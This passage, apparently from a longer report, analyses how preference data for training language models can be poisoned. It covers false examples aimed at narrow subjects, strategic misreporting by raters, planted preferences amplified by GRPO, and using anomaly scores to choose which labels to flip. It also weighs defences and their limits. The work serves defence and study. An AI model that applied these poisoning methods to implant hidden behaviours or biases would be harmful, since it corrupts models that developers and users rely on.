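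The experiments by Hillel and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a test with false financial news, training on 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones was enough to raise the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. They concluded that the number of false examples matters more than their share.

The two results can both be right, because honest data only counteracts a change if it covers the same subject. Ten thousand ordinary conversations contain few comparisons about a particular headline, so adding more of them hardly lengthens g. A large dataset is therefore good protection against an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour everywhere and has to outweigh all the data, but not against one who wants to change its answers on an obscure subject and only has to outweigh the few honest pairs about it.

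### Raters who misreport to get their way

A rater who does not want to damage the model may still misreport their preferences to bring the model's behavior closer to what they want. This differs from honest disagreement because the recorded choice does not reflect what the rater thinks of the two answers.

The example of feedback on a short story shows how this can pay. The gentle critique won with an average of 70%, against 60% for the blunt one, which 60% of raters ranked first. Now suppose some of those raters, who honestly put the rambling critique last, rank it above the gentle one instead. If they make up a share m of all raters, the gentle critique's average falls to

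0.7 − m/2

The blunt critique keeps its 60%, so it wins once m is above 20%, which is a third of the raters who prefer it, without any of them lying about their favourite.

Wang and colleagues point out that even professional annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, under any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one voter decides everything or chance plays a part. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. A contractor who is paid by the hour and doesn't know how others will vote has little reason to misreport, whereas volunteers with strong political views and a shared plan have more.

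Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer can make manipulation worse. With Meta's large margins, if an answer already scores 1 point above its rival, the slope of the loss is 0.50 when the annotator grades it "slightly better" and 0.88 when they exaggerate and grade it "significantly better". The exaggeration therefore pushes the scores apart almost twice as strongly.

Some rules for combining raters' preferences leave raters less to gain from misreporting. Suppose three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the developer aims for the average, which is 200. The third rater can raise the average to 300 by claiming to want 600 words, but no claim of theirs can raise the median above 200. Using the median works for a single quantity such as length, but whole answers differ in many ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presented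 at NeurIPS, is part of the research on training methods that don't reward misreporting.

### Whether GRPO avoids the problem

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers and supplies the reward, because there are no preference labels to flip. Someone could still tamper with the tests or the reference solutions.

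But GRPO uses rewards without determining where they come from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains that the reward can come from a program, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model trained on preferences. The paper uses preference reward models for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. The experiments by Duan and colleagues confirm that the source matters, because they succeeded with Flow-GRPO, among other methods.

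GRPO can amplify a small planted preference because it scales rewards by their spread within each group. If four images would each score 22, but an altered reward model adds 0.01 to the one containing the attacker's subject, that image gets the same advantage as if the model had added a whole point. In real groups, the scores also differ for other reasons, which weakens the effect.

A final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not necessarily undo the effects of earlier stages, such as the DPO stage Olmo 3's developers used. Sanderson and colleagues found that later training on clean data could suppress a planted behaviour, but they argue that this deactivates the behaviour without removing it, since altered preferences could bring it back.

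### Defences and their limits

Collecting several labels for each comparison gives only limited protection against a dishonest paid rater when the better answer is hard to identify. Suppose one of 40 contractors is dishonest and the honest ones pick the better answer 84% of the time, as in the simplest explanation of OpenAI's agreement rate. With one label per comparison, the dishonest contractor decides 2.5% of the outcomes. With three labels from different people, the dishonest contractor labels 7.5% of the comparisons, but decides only those where the other two raters disagree, which is about 27% of them. That is 2.0% of all outcomes, at three times the cost. Three labels help much more on obvious comparisons. If honest contractors are right 99% of the time, the dishonest one decides only about 0.15% of outcomes.

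Repeated labels also help to identify dishonest raters. A contractor who reversed every choice would agree with colleagues 27.4% of the time instead of 72.6%, and would stand out after a few dozen comparisons. One who reversed a tenth of their choices would alter only 0.25% of the data and would agree with colleagues 68.1% of the time. A developer would need about 400 repeated comparisons, nearly half of an average contractor's prompts, to distinguish this drop reliably from chance variation, and a contractor with unusual taste could look the same. Repeated labels don't help when honest raters choose the planted output, as in the attack with altered images.

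Limiting how much each person can submit addresses the problem of volunteers and users who submit a great deal, but it works only if accounts are hard to create. An attack on a narrow subject may also fit within the limit. OpenAI accepted up to 200 prompts from each customer, but the same limit on ratings wouldn't have stopped the attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated, which used 200 false examples. A limit per subject would be more useful, together with a rule that feedback on a factual claim counts only if it comes from several unconnected users.

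Anomaly checks look for pairs that don't fit the rest of the data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a second network to break down a reward model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and picked out 32 that concern safety. They then scored each preference pair by how much safer the preferred answer appeared to be. Retraining the reward model without a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs made it better at judging safety.

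An attacker could also use these scores to choose which pairs to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, the reward model got much worse at judging safety, while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. A developer who tracks only an overall average could miss such damage. The check also requires a developer to decide in advance which quality to protect, so a check for safety wouldn't find pairs that promote a brand. The cleaning experiment removed doubtful labels from an ordinary dataset, which is easier than finding labels that someone has chosen to look plausible.

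Developers can also change the loss so that false labels do less harm. One such method, rDPO, assumes that a known share ε of the labels is wrong. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as recorded and ℓ′ is the loss with the two answers exchanged, rDPO uses

loss = ((1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this expression equals the loss on the correct labels, because the contributions from the flipped pairs cancel. But an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If 1% of the labels are false and they cover every pair on one subject, the error rate on that subject is 100%, and correcting for a 1% error rate has almost no effect there.

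*TPO* (2026) compares rDPO and other robust losses on data with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, both at random and by deliberate selection. It measures how accurately the trained models predict unaltered preferences. This is a good test of general damage, but an attack on one narrow subject could succeed without lowering average accuracy much.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defence against deliberate flips of preference labels. In log-linear DPO, the effect of a flip depends only on β and the difference between the two answers' features, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. One version of the defence removes the K pairs whose flips would do the most damage, and another gives them less weight. If the attacker flips at most K labels, the researchers can prove a limit on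 how far the attack moves the training gradient.

This protection can change the gradient by up to 4βK/N even if nobody has attacked the data, because it removes K of the N pairs. It removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which probably include many of the clear comparisons that Meta found most valuable. The developer also has to guess K. The main guarantees apply to log-linear policies. Beyond those, Yang and colleagues have tried the methods only on small networks, so it's unclear how well the methods would protect a large language model.

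The most practical protection for datasets from outside suppliers is a record of who made each choice, when, and which model produced the outputs. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can then remove everything they submitted and train again. Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user IDs make this possible for its choices. A published checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would also let researchers confirm that their copy matches the original, though not that the original choices were honest.

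Good benchmark results cannot replace such records. In the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues, the altered dataset raised the Qwen model's win rate for helpfulness from 58.2% to 76.5%, because nine tenths of the pairs were genuine. A developer who judged the dataset by that score would have had good reason to keep using it.
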